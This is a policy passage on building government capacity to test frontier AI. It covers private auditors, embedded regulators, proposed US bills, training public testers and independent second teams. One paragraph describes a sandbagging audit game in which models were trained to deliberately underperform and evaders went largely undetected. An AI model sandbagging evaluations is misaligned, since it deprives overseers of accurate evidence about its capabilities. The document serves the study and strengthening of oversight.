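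Developers might also dismiss every unfavourable rerun as the result of poor elicitation. Publishing the instructions, tools and computing limits used in both the original test and the rerun would let others check that claim. Where publication would help attackers, an outside reviewer could compare the two setups in confidence.

The fines available today would add little to the deterrent. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a company with a one-in-ten chance of being caught faces an expected fine of at most $100,000, which is tiny compared with the revenue from a frontier model. A public correction could hurt the company more, especially if its customers include banks and governments. The differences therefore have to be public, at least in outline, even when the method is not.

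### Private auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want independent auditors to do most of the checking. Their January 2026 paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, describes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

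Private auditors can see confidential material, and they can pay higher salaries and hire faster than a ministry. California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

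An audit can reveal an error that a regulator's own staff would have missed. It does not make the staff better at finding the next one, because the auditor is the one who gains experience. Whether audits reduce the regulator's reliance on others or only shift it from developers to auditors depends largely on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and who can check the work.

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on their results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it. The ban on paying for results is necessary but not sufficient, because an auditor on a fixed fee still wants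 the company to hire it again next year.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked can greatly affect whether they report truthfully. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had technicians remeasure some of the readings. Auditors became about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

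A government could copy most of this for AI. It could charge developers a levy, assign auditors at random and pay them itself. Random assignment would be harder, because few auditors can test for biological risks and some of them may have worked for the developer. The main obstacle would be rechecking the audits. In Gujarat, technicians could do this by putting an instrument in a chimney, but rechecking an AI audit takes people who could have done the audit themselves.

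Private audits do not remove the need for public testers. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared audits in nine regulated settings and estimated that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States may need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. They propose that public staff take part directly in the safety-critical tests that require deep access to a model, and that private firms do much of the rest under public oversight.

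For illustration, 300 testers at £150,000 each, including overheads, would cost £45 million a year before computing. Metreweli put the British institute's total annual funding at £80 million and the world's spending on AI at more than £2 trillion, according to Business Quarter. The world therefore spends more than £25,000 on AI for every £1 the institute receives. Employing the testers would take more than half of the institute's funding but would cost little relative to spending on AI.

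Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the British institute help set requirements for auditors, and that the national accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. This would use the institute's expertise without requiring it to do every audit. They also cite a government estimate that Britain's AI assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. A government that expects to earn money from exporting audits has some reason to overlook its auditors' faults, so the people who certify auditors should not also be responsible for promoting the industry.

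Auditors can become politically vulnerable too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement focused on how to do the most good, in which many people worry about AI. Those ties don't show that an auditor's measurements are wrong, but a government that relied on two or three such groups could lose most of its evidence at once if a new administration refused to work with them.

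### Officials inside companies

Three American bills, none of which is law, would give outsiders more access to developers. All three would also create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills' main provisions.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
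| Access | Through those organisations | Through those organisations, before release | Direct, before internal use or release |
| Safety rules | No binding federal standards | A licence for advanced models | Binding standards set by the government |
| Power to block | The government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | The commerce secretary can block a release |

Under the MONITOR bill, a developer would have to wait for the regulator's approval, so a regulator with too few skilled staff would either delay harmless models or approve models it did not understand. Under the FRONTIER bill, such a regulator would mostly let models through, because it would have to find a reason to act. Both bills rely on independent organisations to test models, so those organisations would gain much of the testing experience.

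The FRONTIER Act was introduced in July with Republican sponsors and a promise of uniform national rules in place of differing state ones (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but its original Republican sponsor has not formally sponsored it. MONITOR's sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, had called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising suggestions in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

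The SAFE AI Act would do the most to improve the government's own ability to judge risk. Evaluators inside a company could see which results surprised its engineers and ask questions that outsiders would not think to ask. They could rerun a test before the company had written it up. They would also see models in internal use, which matters if companies increasingly use unreleased models to build the next ones. The draft would also let the American evaluation body limit how fast capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight.

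The sponsors of a bipartisan AI safety bill released an outline on 19 November and asked experts for comments. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as a minimum standard that states can add to, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. That power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after ten weeks. At that pace, a developer could release seven more models before the evaluators arrived.

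Staffing would also be difficult. To give each of five developers a team as large as those the Federal Reserve assigned to the biggest American banks, the government would need 75 to 100 evaluators, plus headquarters staff. The existing American centre would have to grow several times over and recruit largely from the companies its evaluators would be watching.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), another American proposal, would also put examiners inside companies. It cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in contractors' factories to oversee the work as it happens. Those staff can check the product against a contract and a specification, but AI has no agreed equivalent. To fill that gap, the framework proposes a published scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. Several agencies would write the scale within six months, which is very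 fast given that developers themselves call some of their thresholds preliminary.

Even with a legal right to information, officials stationed at an AI developer may become too friendly with its staff, as some American bank examiners did. The regulator could therefore keep a second team at its own headquarters that has no social contact with the developer and reruns some of the stationed officials' tests. If those officials consistently rated models as safer than the second team did, their managers would have a reason to reassign them.

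Britain has so far adopted only a principle. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four "guardrails" for an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. According to the Prime Minister's Office, one is that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks". All three American bills would meet that condition, but so might a review that the developer paid for and could veto. Burnham did not say who the experts would be, what they could demand to see, or what would happen if a company refused.

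Burnham also offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, and other countries its expertise. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The principle will have much more practical effect if those standards require access to raw test records and let evaluators publish that a company has withheld something.

### Giving public staff practice

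Most of these schemes depend on a supply of skilled public testers that does not yet exist. The committee's report calls for Britain to "retain, resource and constantly refresh" its capabilities at the frontier. Hiring from developers is the fastest way to do that, but governments can also train their existing staff.

Officials could rotate through the testing institute. A health regulator, for example, could send an employee to write and run tests for six months and then return. With ten places, an institute could train 20 people a year. If a fifth of them left government annually, starting a year after their training, about 49 of the 60 people trained over three years would still work in government at the end. They would understand the institute's reports and know whom to ask about a doubtful one. Organisations with a single expert gatekeeper lack such staff. Rotation within government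 also avoids the conflict of interest in a secondment from a developer.

This would take up the time of the institute's own experts, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff, whom they consider its most important asset. Six months may also be too short for someone without a technical background. It would be better to send fewer people and have each complete a piece of work, such as rerunning a published test and defending the result, than to send many people who only observe.

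Joint research can teach a public body's staff methods that no system card explains. When working with a developer, the body should insist on writing part of the code, keeping the raw results and being free to publish. Otherwise it may gain little beyond a credit on the paper. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute instead work with ARIA, the British research funder, on subjects that companies have neglected, such as ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. This would build staff skills without needing a developer's permission.

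Universities could train testers who have never worked for a developer, and university researchers are freer than officials to criticise both companies and governments. They would need enough computing power, because a university that could afford only short test runs would tend to underestimate frontier models. Publicly funded computing could help. The Tony Blair Institute's joint paper recommended public investment in computing alongside any AI law, though it was for AI research in general rather than for testing specifically.

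All these people can practise on open-weight models. Testers can also alter these models themselves, which allows exercises that would be impossible with a closed model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by researchers from the British institute and elsewhere, describes one such exercise. One team trained some of five models to underperform deliberately under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably.

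An official learns more from losing that contest than from reading that models may hide their abilities. Employers could use similar contests to measure skill directly, by planting a known flaw each year and seeing whether a team finds it. A falling success rate on flaws of similar difficulty would be the first solid evidence that a public body was losing its ability to judge risk. The evidence would be imperfect, because the best open models are some months behind the closed ones and a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arose in training.

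### Who checks the testers

Putting all of a government's AI testers in one body lets them share equipment, learn from each other and earn a reputation that attracts more good people. But if that body employs everyone in government who understands AI testing, nobody else in government can tell when it is wrong, and ministers would have to rely on its word as they had relied on the companies'.

The British institute faced this problem after its cyber test went wrong in July 2026, and it asked METR, an American group, for an outside review. METR is capable, but it is small, relies on developers for access, and is not accountable to the British Parliament.

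A second team can greatly reduce errors if it is independent of the first. Suppose each team misses a serious flaw 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4 percent of the time. But if half of each team's misses come from something they share, such as the same software or training, both will miss it about 11 percent of the time. A second team that uses Inspect, hires from the same companies and takes advice from the same outside groups will therefore reduce errors much less than an independent one would.

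Dividing the experts could also make them less effective. If a team achieves little until it reaches a certain size, four groups of five people could achieve less than one group of 20. A country with few specialists might do better to keep one large testing body, give its regulator a team just big enough to rerun the body's most important tests, and pay a university or a foreign institute to examine the rest. The outsiders should choose for themselves which tests to examine.
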